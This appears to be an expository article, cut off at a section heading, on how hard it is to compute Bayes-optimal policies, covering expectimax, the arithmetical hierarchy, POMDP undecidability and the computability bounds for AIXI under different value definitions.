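# Computability and complexity of Bayes-optimal policies for restricted environment classes

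## What does a Bayes-optimal agent have to compute?

A Bayes-optimal agent is an idealised decision-maker that does not know which environment it is in. It starts with a class of possible environments and a prior, which gives each one a positive weight. At every step it takes the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over the class according to the weights and what it has observed so far. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists use such agents as a standard of rational action under uncertainty. The definition determines which actions are best but gives no method for finding them, and how hard they are to find depends greatly on the class. For two small environments and a few steps, a person can work them out by hand. For the class of all environments that a program can approximate from below, no program finds the best action after every history. Computability theory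 studies which of these problems an algorithm can solve at all, and complexity theory studies how much time and memory the solvable ones need.

### Environments, policies and rewards

At each step t, the agent chooses an action aₜ and the environment then returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward, here a number between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) defines a policy as a function from histories to actions (or to probabilities over actions), and an environment as a function from a history and an action to probabilities for the next percept. This definition of an environment is broad enough that an early action may affect a reward a thousand steps later, and one mistake may eliminate every reward after it.

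An environment is a measure if the probabilities of the possible next percepts always sum to one, and a semimeasure if they may sum to less. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) interprets the missing probability as the chance that the environment ends and no further percept arrives. Semimeasures arise because a program that outputs percepts one by one may at some point compute forever without producing another, and no general test can detect this in advance.

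Rewards can go on for ever, so their plain sum may be infinite. The usual remedy is to multiply the reward at step t by a weight γₜ, chosen so that the weights have a finite sum. Under geometric discounting, γₜ is the t-th power of a fixed number γ below 1. Discounting also limits how far ahead the agent has to look. If Γₜ is the sum of all weights from step t onwards, and values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, then an agent at step t that ignores all rewards from step m on misjudges the value by at most Γₘ/Γₜ, as Leike proves. With γ = 0.9, the next 44 steps have about 99 per cent of the remaining weight.

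Without a condition of this kind, there may be no optimal policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a utility function under which the agent should eventually take a certain action, but always does better by waiting one more step. Leike and Hutter cite a 2014 theorem by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter that guarantees an optimal policy for every environment if the sets of actions and percepts are finite, rewards are bounded and discount weights are summable.

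### The Bayes mixture and the expectimax formula

Let ν₁, ν₂, … be the environments in the class and w₁, w₂, … their prior weights. The Bayes mixture ξ is their weighted sum:

ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = w₁ · ν₁(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) + w₂ · ν₂(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) + …

Each term in the mixture ξ is the weight of one environment times the probability of the percepts so far in that environment, given the actions. The mixture is itself an environment. To predict the next percept, the agent divides the value of ξ for the sequence that includes that percept by its value for the sequence so far. This gives the same result as updating every weight by Bayes' rule and then averaging the environments' predictions using the new weights. An agent that plans optimally in ξ therefore needs no separate learning procedure, because its plan already accounts for whatever it will find out. Hutter (2003) points out in *Universal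 Algorithmic Intelligence* that a probability distribution over deterministic environments can represent either real randomness in the world or the agent's ignorance of which deterministic world it is in. The formula for the best action is the same in both cases.

That formula goes by the name expectimax. For a history h that ends just before step t, the optimal value is

V*(h) = maxₐ Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) · [γₜ · r + V*(h a e)]

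where r is the reward in percept e and h a e is the history one step longer. (Dividing by Γₜ gives the scaled version.) Unrolling the formula produces an alternation: a maximum over the agent's first action, an average over the percepts that may follow, a maximum over the second action, and so on down to the horizon. It resembles the minimax search of a chess program, with chance in the place of the opponent. The Bayes-optimal action is any action that attains the first maximum.

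A class of two environments illustrates the formula. Action A always gives a reward of 0.5. Action B always gives 1 in environment 1 and 0 in environment 2. Environment 1 has prior weight 0.4, and rewards are not discounted. With one step left, A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4, so the agent takes A.

With two steps left, B becomes the better first action. If the agent begins with B, it receives 1 with probability 0.4, learns that it is in environment 1, takes B again and ends with a total of 2. With probability 0.6 it receives 0, learns that it is in environment 2, switches to A and ends with 0.5. The average is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. If it begins with A, it receives 0.5 and learns nothing, so the last step is worth 0.5 and the total is 1.0. The agent therefore takes B, despite its lower expected immediate payoff, because B reveals the environment. Leike makes the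 general point that Bayes-optimal policies, though often treated as pure exploitation, explore whenever the expected benefit justifies the expected loss of reward.

The example also shows why one cannot solve each environment separately and combine the answers. An agent that knew the environment from the start would earn 2 in environment 1 and 1 in environment 2, or 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 on average, but the best policy for the mixture earns only 1.1. Leike proves that, in general, the optimal value of the mixture never exceeds the weighted average of the separate optimal values, with the weights updated on the history. The shortfall arises because the agent must use one policy for all the environments it cannot yet tell apart.

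The formula can be hard to compute for two reasons. The first is the size of the search. With two actions and three percepts, there are 6ᵐ paths of length m, or about 10³⁴ for the 44 steps above. Searching them all is infeasible in practice, but possible in principle because their number is finite. The second reason is the mixture. If the class is infinite, or if its members are programs that may never finish, a computer may be unable to obtain the probabilities used in the search.

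### Degrees of uncomputability

The arithmetical hierarchy ranks uncomputable problems by difficulty. Each problem is a question about numbers or programs whose condition for "yes" can be written as a string of quantifiers ("there is", "for every") in front of a relation that a program can check. The level depends on how often the two kinds of quantifier alternate. The string begins with "there is" at a Sigma level and with "for every" at a Pi level. A problem is at a Delta level if it has both a Sigma and a Pi definition at that level.

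| Level | Form of the condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delta-1 | a program decides it | the number n is prime |
| Sigma-1 | there is a k such that … | program p halts |
| Pi-1 | for every k … | program p never halts |
| Delta-2 | both Sigma-2 and Pi-2 | program p halts and program q never halts |
| Sigma-2 | there is a j such that for every k … | program p halts on only finitely many inputs |
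| Pi-2 | for every j there is a k such that … | program p halts on every input |
| Delta-3 | both Sigma-3 and Pi-3 | program p halts on every input and program q does not |

A Sigma-1 problem allows a one-sided procedure, which runs p and answers "yes" if p halts. While p is still running, the answer remains undetermined. For a Delta-2 problem, a program can revise its guess until it is right, but there is in general no way to tell when it has made its last revision. For the example in the table, the program starts with "no", changes to "yes" if p halts, and goes back to "no" if q halts as well. It changes its guess at most twice and eventually settles on the right answer, but an observer can't rule out another change while the guess is "yes". Leike and Hutter call such procedures anytime algorithms. They argue that an ideal of rational action must lie at Delta-2 or below to guide practical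 work, because no ordinary program can approach anything higher in this way. At Delta-3, the same guessing strategy works only for a machine with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program halts.

Upper bounds place a problem at or below a level. Theorists express lower bounds as hardness. For example, a problem is Sigma-1-hard if a program can translate every Sigma-1 problem into it, so a solver for that problem would solve them all.

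Values and probabilities are real numbers, and the hierarchy extends to them. A real-valued function is computable if a program can approximate it to any requested accuracy. It is lower semicomputable if a program can produce an increasing sequence of fractions that converges to its value. The program need not indicate how close each fraction is to that value. *Subshifts on groups and computable analysis* (2025) gives a standard example, the sum of 2⁻ᵉ over every number e in the halting set. A program can run all programs side by side and add a term whenever one halts, so its running total approaches the full sum from below. No program can compute the sum to arbitrary accuracy, because we could then read off from its binary digits which programs halt.

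A function is limit computable if a program's successive answers converge to its value. The answers may approach from both sides and need not come with a known error bound. The quotient of two lower semicomputable numbers is a typical case, because the approximations to the numerator and denominator both increase, so their quotient can rise or fall. *Computability of extender sets in multidimensional subshifts* (2024) describes how real numbers are ranked by the number of alternating limit operations needed to reach them from the computable ones.

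Leike and Hutter call a function f computable if a program can decide, for every input x and fraction q, whether f(x) > q. We use "computable" in a weaker sense, which requires only that a program can approximate f(x) to any accuracy. For example, let f(n) be 2⁻ˢ if program n halts after exactly s steps, and 0 if it never halts. This f is computable in the weaker sense, since running program n for 20 steps gives f(n) to within a millionth and longer runs give any accuracy. But it is not computable in Leike and Hutter's sense, because deciding whether f(n) > 0 would solve the halting problem. Much of the confusion about planning comes from this difference between approximating a number and comparing it with another.

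### Hidden state and the cost of solvable problems

Most practical work restricts the environment much more severely. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent observes the current state, and the probabilities of what happens next depend only on that state and the agent's action. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the state evolves in the same way, but the agent sees only observations that depend on it. The state set is normally finite. Leike notes that allowing infinitely many states makes every environment a POMDP, because the histories themselves can serve as states.

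An agent in a POMDP can replace its history by a belief state, the probability distribution over hidden states given everything that has happened. After action a and percept e, the new belief in a state s′ is proportional to

P(e | s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

where b is the old belief. In the two-environment example the belief comes down to one number, the probability of environment 1. It starts at 0.4, stays there after A, and jumps to 1 or 0 after B. Belief states turn a POMDP into an MDP whose states the agent can observe, but at a price that *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs* (2022) describes: this belief MDP is in general infinite, even when the original POMDP has only a handful of states.

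When a problem is decidable, complexity classes measure its cost as a function of the length of the input:

- P contains the problems that an algorithm solves in time bounded by a polynomial in the input length.
- NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm solves with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
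- EXPTIME contains the problems that an algorithm solves in time bounded by 2 to the power of a polynomial.

Each class contains the one before it. Mathematicians have proved that P is smaller than EXPTIME, but not which of the inclusions in between are strict. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. Leike and Hutter note that planning in an MDP is complete for P, so it is tractable by the usual standard. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) proves that planning with hidden state is PSPACE-hard even over a finite horizon. This holds even for an approximate version, in which the value is guaranteed either to reach the threshold or to miss it by a stated margin. In the proof, the margin shrinks exponentially with the length of the logical formula that the POMDP encodes.

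### Three tasks that go by the name of planning

"Solving" an environment can mean at least three things. The threshold problem asks whether the optimal value exceeds a given number. The exact-action problem asks for an action that attains the maximum in the expectimax formula. The ε-optimal problem asks for a policy whose value stays within a chosen ε of the optimum after every history.

Some optimal values can be computed to any accuracy. For a discounted POMDP with known rational probabilities, for example, a program can cut off the horizon where the remaining weight is negligible and search the finite tree that is left. To decide whether such a value exceeds a threshold, the program narrows its estimate until the margin of error excludes the threshold. This eventually happens if the value differs from the threshold, but if the two are equal, the program runs forever. The method therefore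 confirms every true claim that the value exceeds the threshold but cannot refute every false one. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction for discounted rewards under partial observation: the value can be approximated to any precision, so the strict threshold problem ("greater than t") is recursively enumerable (Sigma-1), but it is undecidable.

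Ties create the same obstacle for the exact-action problem. If the second reward in the two-environment example has weight γ, beginning with A is worth 0.5 + 0.5γ and beginning with B is worth 0.4 + 0.7γ. The agent should take A when γ is below 0.5 and B when γ is above 0.5. At γ = 0.5, both are worth 0.75, so either action is correct. But a program that receives only increasingly accurate approximations of γ may never determine whether γ is below, equal to or above 0.5.

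No algorithm can always avoid the comparison, even though any choice will do in a tie. To see this, take one decision problem for each program n. Action A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise 0. Action B has the same probabilities unless program n halts and prints "A" or "B". If n halts after s steps and prints "A", B gives the reward with probability 0.5 + 2⁻ˢ. If it prints "B", the probability is 0.5 − 2⁻ˢ. All these probabilities are computable to any accuracy. If an algorithm could output an optimal action for every n, we could write a program that runs this algorithm on the program's own decision problem and prints the resulting action. But if the algorithm outputs A, then B is strictly better, and if it outputs B, then A is strictly better, so no such algorithm exists.

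If a near-optimal policy is enough, the program doesn't have to decide whether two actions have exactly equal value. It can estimate the value of each action closely enough and take the action with the highest estimate. Leike and Hutter use this to show that if the value function is at level Delta-n of the hierarchy, there is an optimal policy at Delta-(n+1) and an epsilon-optimal one at Delta-n. In their proof, they estimate the value of every action to within ε/2 at every history, which limits the loss from a single choice but not the sum of the losses over later steps. Estimating to within ε/2ᵏ⁺² at step k keeps that sum below ε, so the theorem still holds. Epsilon-optimal policies are therefore computable for measures with a computable discount function. For AIXI, the Bayes-optimal agent for all lower semicomputable environments, the tolerance lowers the upper bound from Delta-3 to Delta-2.

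### One algorithm for all environments, or one for each

The input is also ambiguous. In the uniform problem, a single algorithm must work for every environment in the class, given a description of the environment as input. In the non-uniform problem, the environment is fixed and only the history varies, so the algorithm may have facts about that environment built in. This difference can determine whether a problem is decidable. For one particular POMDP and one particular threshold, the answer to the threshold question is "yes" or "no", and one of two trivial programs prints it, so only an infinite family of such questions can be undecidable.

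Leike and Hutter face the same issue with an agent that lives for a fixed number m of steps. Only finitely many policies differ within m steps, so the optimal policy is a finite table that some program contains, even for AIXI. To get an informative result, they treat m as an input and ask for one program that works for every lifetime.

A hardness result for the uniform problem can nevertheless carry over to the non-uniform one. A single environment can include all the decision problems about program n from the argument above by first displaying a random number n, as n ones followed by a zero, and then posing problem n. The history then includes n, and no computable policy is exactly optimal in this environment. Leike and Hutter use the same encoding to prove their lower bounds for one specific environment. Such a construction is harder to carry out in a fixed finite POMDP, and the classical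 undecidability results for POMDPs are uniform, meaning that the POMDP is the input.

These distinctions explain how planning in POMDPs can be undecidable even though near-optimal policies are computable. The undecidable problem is the threshold problem over an infinite horizon, with the POMDP as input. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) reports this result for both discounted and long-run average rewards. The epsilon-optimal problem with discounting is computable, and the same truncated search works for any POMDP.

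The literature does not always distinguish the two. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), a survey, states that finding optimal or near-optimal solutions to discounted infinite-horizon POMDPs is undecidable. The truncation argument and the result of Latha and colleagues show that this is wrong for near-optimal solutions. It would be correct without discounting. *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (2020) restates the known result that no algorithm approximates the highest probability of ever reaching a goal state in a POMDP. In that problem, later outcomes count as much as earlier ones, so a finite search gives no bound on the value it has left out.

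## How uncomputable is the optimal action for the universal class of environments?

The universal class contains every lower semicomputable environment, and AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent for it. The main difficulty is that no program can evaluate AIXI's mixture to a known accuracy. The length of the horizon matters less because discounting limits the value of distant rewards, as it does in a POMDP. Leike and Hutter's upper bounds are Delta-3 for an optimal policy and Delta-2 for an ε-optimal one, assuming that the agent values every reward it receives. Both bounds rise by one level under the definition of value in Hutter's 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. That definition counts only the rewards in histories that never end.

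### Approximating the mixture from below

AIXI uses a mixture over all lower semicomputable semimeasures, which a program can list, so its class includes environments that may stop producing percepts. Building a mixture over only the computable probability measures would require a list of the programs that compute measures. No algorithm can determine which programs these are, as Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

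AIXI's prior gives an environment ν the weight 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length of the shortest program for ν on a fixed universal machine. A longer search may find a shorter program, so estimates of this weight can rise but never fall. To approximate the mixture ξ, a program at stage k runs the first k environments for k steps each, multiplies the probabilities found so far by the current weight estimates, and adds the products. Later stages can add terms or increase existing ones but never reduce the total, so the estimates rise towards ξ, which makes ξ lower semicomputable.

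This argument requires environments to assign probabilities to whole sequences of percepts. Leike notes that if we defined an environment by lower semicomputable probabilities for the next percept alone, the mixture would no longer be lower semicomputable. This is because the agent's weights change with the history, and updating them involves a division.

### Dividing by the probability of the history

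The effect of this division is easiest to see when there are no actions. In that case, the counterpart of ξ is the Solomonoff prior M, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964 to predict sequences. M(x) is the probability that a universal machine prints a string beginning with x when its input bits are chosen by coin flips. A program can approximate M(x) from below by running the machine on all inputs in parallel and adding 2⁻ⁿ whenever the machine has printed x after reading an input of n bits.

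To predict how likely y is to follow x, we need the quotient M(xy)/M(x). Suppose that successive estimates of the numerator are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and those of the denominator are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Neither estimate ever decreases, but the quotient falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and then returns to 0.5. The quotient still converges, because M(x) is positive for every finite string and division is continuous away from zero. If the estimates are within δ < g of the true values f = M(xy) and g = M(x), the error of the quotient is at most δ(f + g)/(g(g − δ)), which goes to zero as δ does. The quotient is therefore limit computable, although the program cannot determine how small δ is at any stage.

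The distinction between approximating a number and comparing it with another matters here too. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, express the comparison M(xy)/M(x) > q in two forms, writing φ(x, k) for the estimate of M(x) at stage k:

- for every m there is a k such that φ(xy, k)/φ(x, m) > q;
- there is a k such that φ(xy, k)/φ(x, m) > q for all sufficiently large m.

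They present these conditions as equivalent, which would put the comparison at Delta-2. But if the quotient is exactly q and the estimates keep rising, the "for every m" condition holds and the "there is a k" condition fails, so this argument does not in general place the strict comparison at Delta-2. The estimates still converge, which is all the theorems about policies require. The journal version of both 2015 papers is *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017; in print 2018). In it, Leike and Hutter remark that their results also hold under a slightly different definition of computability.

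M is only a semimeasure. A program that prints only 01 contributes to M(01) but not to M(010) or M(011), so their sum is less than M(01). Solomonoff's normalisation rescales the probabilities of the next symbol at every step to sum to one, keeping their ratio. It uses only sums, products and quotients of M's values, so the result is limit computable.

Another way to deal with the missing probability is to discard every program that prints only finitely many symbols. This gives the measure mixture, whose value for x is the limit, as n grows, of the total weight that M gives to the extensions of x by n symbols. The total falls with n because more programs have stopped printing. Whether a program prints forever is a Pi-2 question, like whether it halts on every input, so the measure mixture is harder to compute than M.

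| Version of the prior | Probability of a string | Probability of a continuation, given the string so far |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff prior M | Sigma-1 (lower semicomputable) | Delta-2 |
| Normalised M | Delta-2 | Delta-2 |
| Measure mixture | Pi-2 | Delta-3 |
| Normalised measure mixture | Delta-3 | Delta-3 |

Leike and Hutter also show that these levels cannot be lowered, but for the two versions of the measure mixture they prove this only for particular universal machines.

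### From probabilities to values

AIXI needs expected rewards as well as probabilities. Write ξ(h) for the mixture's probability of the percepts in history h, given the actions in h. For a horizon m and a history h that ends just before step t, let

Uₘ(h) = maxₐ Σₑ [γₜ · r · ξ(h a e) + Uₘ(h a e)]

with Uₘ = 0 once the history has m steps. This is the expectimax formula multiplied by ξ(h), which postpones the division until the end. (Leike and Hutter write the same quantity as a single string of maxima and sums, followed by all the rewards. Read literally, their version counts an early reward once for every possible continuation.)

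Every operation in the formula preserves approximation from below. If the estimates of ξ and of the discount weights rise, then so do their products with non-negative rewards, the sums of these products and the maximum over actions. A longer horizon can only add reward, so Uₘ(h) also rises with m. Its limit U(h) is therefore lower semicomputable. The optimal value is

V*(h) = U(h) / (ξ(h) · Γₜ)

where Γₜ is the sum of the remaining discount weights. The denominator is lower semicomputable too, so V* is limit computable, for the same reason as the predictions of M. The proof uses no property of ξ beyond lower semicomputability. The same bound therefore applies to the optimal value in any single environment of the class, provided that the history has positive probability there.

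### The price of exact ties

At a given history, the denominator is the same for all actions, so the agent has to compare the numbers U(ha) for the available actions a to choose the best one. A program's estimates of these numbers all rise as it runs, and an action with a lower estimate at one stage may overtake the others later.

A halting oracle removes part of this difficulty because it can determine whether a number's rising estimates will ever exceed a given fraction. A machine with the oracle can therefore compute the number to any accuracy. It can then confirm that one action is strictly better than another, but it still cannot confirm a tie.

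Leike and Hutter break ties by fixing an order on the actions. Their policy takes action a if a is strictly better than every action before it in the order and at least as good as every action after it. The strict comparisons are Sigma-2 conditions and the non-strict ones are Pi-2 conditions, so their conjunction is Delta-3. This gives the upper bound for exactly optimal behaviour.

The exact policy is easier than most Delta-3 problems. A machine with a halting oracle can start with a list of all actions, remove an action whenever it confirms that another is strictly better, and always answer with the first action still on the list. With n actions, it changes its answer at most n − 1 times. With two actions, it changes its answer at most once, but until it does, it cannot rule out a change.

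As with computable values, allowing a small tolerance removes the need to recognise ties, so a machine with the oracle can compute a near-optimal action. An ordinary program can compute in the limit anything that such a machine can compute, so this action is Delta-2.

If the ordinary program always switched to the action with the highest current estimate, it might alternate forever between two equally good actions whose estimates keep overtaking each other. It can avoid this by keeping its current action until another action's estimate is higher by a fixed margin. Once the estimates have nearly settled, every further switch leads to a better action, so the switching stops. The final action falls short of the best by at most the margin.

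### Small losses that add up

Leike and Hutter's proof bounds the loss from each choice but not the total loss. It uses a grid of values spaced ε/2 apart and assigns each action the lowest grid point within ε/2 of that action's value. The policy takes the action with the highest grid point and breaks ties using the preset order.

Suppose discounting is geometric with γ = 0.9 and the tolerance is ε = 0.1. Action A always gives a reward of 0.64 and action B always gives 0.24. The optimal value is 0.64, on the scale where a constant reward r is worth r. Taking B once and then always A is worth 0.1 × 0.24 + 0.9 × 0.64 = 0.60. On a grid with spacing 0.05, the rule assigns 0.60 to both actions. If B comes first in the order of preference, the agent takes B. It faces the same choice at every later step, so it always takes B. Its value is then 0.24 instead of 0.64, a loss of 0.4, which is four times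 the tolerance.

Leike's thesis repeats the 2015 proof without adding up the losses, so we derive the general bound here. Suppose that each choice costs at most d, meaning that the chosen action would be within d of the best if the agent acted optimally afterwards. Let Lₜ be the largest total loss from step t onwards. Then

Lₜ ≤ d + (Γₜ₊₁/Γₜ) · Lₜ₊₁

because a loss that starts one step later affects only the share Γₜ₊₁/Γₜ of the remaining weight. Under geometric discounting this share is γ, and the total is at most d + γd + γ²d + … = d/(1 − γ). In the example d is 0.04 and 1 − γ is 0.1, so the bound is 0.4, which is exactly what the agent loses.

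With geometric discounting, it would be enough to reduce the loss from each choice by the constant factor 1 − γ, but this doesn't work for every discount function. If the weight of step t is 1/t², the current reward carries less than 1/t of the remaining weight. Suppose A gives 0.64 as before and B gives nothing. From step 16 onwards, B followed by A forever is worth at least 0.60, so the two actions again tie under the rule. If the tie goes to B, the agent keeps taking B and gets no reward from then on. A finer grid would delay this but not prevent it.

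The remedy, as noted earlier, is to increase the precision over time. If the agent estimates every value to within ε · 2⁻ᵗ⁻¹ at step t, the estimate of the best action may be too low by this amount and that of the chosen action too high by the same amount, so the choice costs less than ε · 2⁻ᵗ. The total loss from step t onwards is then below

ε · (2⁻ᵗ + 2⁻ᵗ⁻¹ + 2⁻ᵗ⁻² + …) = ε · 2¹⁻ᵗ

which is ε at the first step and less at every later one. A program can work out the required precision from the length of the history, so the policy remains at Delta-2 and the theorem holds for every summable discount function. Leike and Hutter themselves remark that ε may shrink over time at any computable rate, although they use this to make the policy's value converge to the optimum, not to control the accumulated loss.

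### Rewards in histories that end

The expectimax formula counts each reward when it arrives, whatever happens afterwards. Leike and Hutter call the resulting value recursive. Hutter's 2005 definition for an infinite horizon, which they call iterative, adds up the rewards over a stretch of m steps and then lets m grow. Write E[X ; reach k] for the expectation of X when we replace X by zero in every history that ends before step k. At the first step, and before scaling, a policy's two values are:

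- recursive: E[γ₁r₁ ; reach 1] + E[γ₂r₂ ; reach 2] + E[γ₃r₃ ; reach 3] + …
- iterative: the limit, as m grows, of E[γ₁r₁ + … + γₘrₘ ; reach m]

The two are equal under a measure, because the history continues forever with probability one, but under a semimeasure they can recommend opposite actions. Leike and Hutter give an example with a single decision. Action A gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. Action B gives a tiny reward, say 0.001, and then the environment continues forever without further reward. With γ = 0.9, the first reward carries a tenth of the total weight.

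| First action | Recursive value | Iterative value |
|---|---|---|
| A: reward 1, then the environment ends | 0.1 | 0 |
| B: reward 0.001, then it continues | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The iterative agent takes B and gives up a reward a thousand times larger. The small reward can be any positive number, so this ratio has no upper limit. Leike and Hutter conclude that the iterative agent does not maximise expected reward. They describe its value as conditional on surviving forever, but the formula does not divide by the probability of survival, as a conditional expectation would. If the environment ended after A with probability one half, the iterative value of A would be 0.05 rather than 0.1.

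Hutter's definition was a natural one to write down, since it carries minimax search over to environments with chance. In the journal version, Leike and Hutter rewrite all their results in terms of the recursive value, which they call "arguably the correct one". (The notation changed along the way. In the 2015 paper on AIXI, V stands for the iterative value and W for the recursive one, and Leike's thesis swaps the two letters.)

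The iterative value is also harder to compute. In the example, A's estimate is 0.1 for a horizon of one step and 0 for two steps. In general, a longer horizon adds new rewards but also removes old ones from histories that have since ended, so the estimates no longer rise steadily. Even with discounting, no finite horizon gives a guaranteed accuracy, because the environment may end just after it and cancel all the earlier reward.

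To compute the iterative value, a program would have to take the limit of the rising estimates of ξ for each m, and then the limit of the results as m grows. Leike and Hutter place this value at Pi-2, compared with Delta-2 for the recursive value. A policy that accepts a small loss is then at Delta-3, and an exactly optimal one is at Delta-4. If the agent has a fixed lifetime, only the first limit remains and the extra level disappears.

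| Rewards that count | Horizon | Value function | Optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rewards received (recursive) | infinite, discounted | Delta-2 | Delta-3 | Delta-2 |
| All rewards received (recursive) | fixed lifetime | Delta-2 | Delta-3 | Delta-2 |
| Only those in histories that never end (iterative) | infinite, discounted | Pi-2 | Delta-4 | Delta-3 |
| Only those in histories that last the whole lifetime (iterative) | fixed lifetime | Delta-2 | Delta-3 | Delta-2 |

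These are upper bounds for AIXI and for every individual environment in the universal class. Leike and Hutter prove lower bounds that match some of them, and all the levels are lower when the environment is a computable measure. The measure mixture discards programs that stop printing, which is the same defect the iterative value has when it discards rewards in histories that stop.

Over a finite horizon, the levels for the recursive value also apply to agents that maximise expected information gain instead of reward. Leike and Hutter show that such an agent has an optimal policy at Delta-3 and an ε-optimal one at Delta-2.

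### Missing probability as death or as ignorance

The recursive value treats the end of the environment as a possible outcome, after which the agent receives nothing. Wyeth and Hutter question whether this is the right way to interpret a semimeasure. They call the probability missing from a semimeasure "semimeasure loss". It may be the probability that the sequence really stops, which for an agent means death, or it may reflect a defect in the predictor, whose program has stopped producing predictions while the world continues.

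If the loss is ignorance, a semimeasure does not determine a single probability distribution. Wyeth and Hutter replace it with a set of distributions, which they call a credal set. Each member assigns every event at least the probability that the semimeasure does, and distributes the missing part among the possible continuations in its own way. To evaluate a policy they use the Choquet integral, a form of expectation that the mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in 1954 and that works for probabilities that do not add up. For a non-negative utility u and a semimeasure ν, it is

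∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, taken over all b from 0 upwards.

This equals the expected utility for an ordinary measure. For the semimeasures in question, it equals the lowest expected utility over the credal set, so an agent that maximises it prepares for the worst continuation.

If rewards are non-negative and can be 0, the Choquet integral of the discounted reward equals the recursive value. This is because the worst possible continuation gives zero reward forever, which has the same value as death. A pessimistic agent that expects the world to continue therefore acts like an agent that expects to die.

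The two interpretations can give different values when 0 is not a possible reward. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each use of action 2 ends the environment with probability one half before the reward arrives. The discount weight of step t is 2⁻ᵗ. If ending means death, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. They note that the Choquet integral for action 2 is higher than 2/3, because the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 at every step. The integral is 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3. Always taking action 2 is then better than always taking action 1, so the agent's best behaviour depends on how we interpret the missing probability.

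The Choquet integral also improves the computability of the value. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if the utility function is non-negative, continuous and lower semicomputable, and the environment is lower semicomputable, then the optimal value at the start is lower semicomputable. Continuity means that a long enough initial part of a history determines its utility to any desired precision. Their proof approximates the values of all deterministic policies in parallel and records the highest estimate so far. Every estimate is therefore a lower bound on the optimal value, whereas an estimate of a limit computable value may be too high. For discounted rewards, this result also follows from the rising estimates of U, but the theorem extends it to a much wider range of goals.

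Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that their theorem does not directly improve on the existing result for policies, that an ε-optimal version of AIXI is limit computable, because that result only needed the value to be limit computable. Lower bounds alone do not show which of two actions is better, since the smaller bound may later rise above the larger one. Conditioning on the history also involves a division, which often destroys lower semicomputability. They avoid the division by maximising an undivided value over the histories that agree with what the agent has seen, which leaves the choice of action unchanged.

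Negative rewards cause a further problem. Subtracting 1 from every reward changes no preference when the environment is a measure, but in a semimeasure it can make an early end the best outcome, because the agent then avoids all later losses. Wyeth and Hutter cite a 2016 paper on this suicidal behaviour, *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter. If ending means death and some rewards are negative, the value is in general no longer lower semicomputable, but it remains limit computable if rewards are bounded. This is because a machine with a halting oracle can still compute the probabilities and discount weights to any accuracy and ignore the steps after which little weight remains. Leike and Hutter assume non-negative rewards for their results about values, but the Delta-2 and Delta-3 bounds for the recursive version do not depend on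 this assumption.

Wyeth and Hutter suggest looking for a well-founded normalisation rather than claiming that ignorance justifies pessimism. Solomonoff's normalisation would not make the optimal policy any less computable. The normalised mixture is a measure, so the recursive and iterative values coincide. A machine with a halting oracle can compute the mixture's predictions to any accuracy and search up to a finite horizon, which again gives an optimal policy at Delta-3 and an ε-optimal one at Delta-2. The normalised agent may still choose differently from AIXI, because it assigns no probability to the environment ending and so has no reason to avoid that.

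## What shows that the universal agent cannot be computed?

Upper bounds such as Delta-3 and Delta-2 limit how hard AIXI's policy can be to compute, but it could still be much easier or even computable. Leike and Hutter rule this out with several lower bounds. One shows only that no program computes AIXI, but it holds for every universal machine, meaning every choice of the programming language that fixes the prior weights. The others place AIXI higher in the arithmetical hierarchy, but each holds only for a specially built environment or universal machine.

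### An environment built against the policy

Suppose that a program computes an optimal policy π for the universal mixture ξ. Leike and Hutter use this program to build an environment μ in which π never earns a reward. At every step, μ runs the program to find which action π would take. The reward is 0 as long as the agent takes that action, and 1 forever from the first step at which it does something else. This environment is deterministic, and it is computable because π is. It therefore belongs to the universal class and has some positive prior weight w.

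An agent that follows π in μ receives nothing but zeros. Let pₜ be the probability that ξ gives to a run of t zeros when the agent follows π. This probability can only fall as t grows, but it never falls below w, because μ alone contributes w to it. It therefore converges to a limit p, which is at least w. After t zeros, the probability that the zeros continue for ever is p/pₜ, and this tends to 1. The value of π in the mixture therefore tends to 0. (Leike and Hutter take this step from a general theorem in Hutter's 2005 book, by which AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy.)

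By Bayes' rule, the weight of μ after t zeros is w/pₜ, which is at least w. Deviating at that point is worth 1 in μ and at least 0 in every other environment, so it is worth at least w in the mixture. Since π is optimal, its value must also be at least w for every t. This contradicts the fact that its value tends to 0, since w is positive.

The size of w affects only how long this takes, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of universal machine. It doesn't depend on how the policy breaks ties either. But the argument doesn't show that AIXI is Sigma-1-hard, only that it is uncomputable, and some uncomputable problems are strictly easier than the halting problem.

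### Questions encoded in ties

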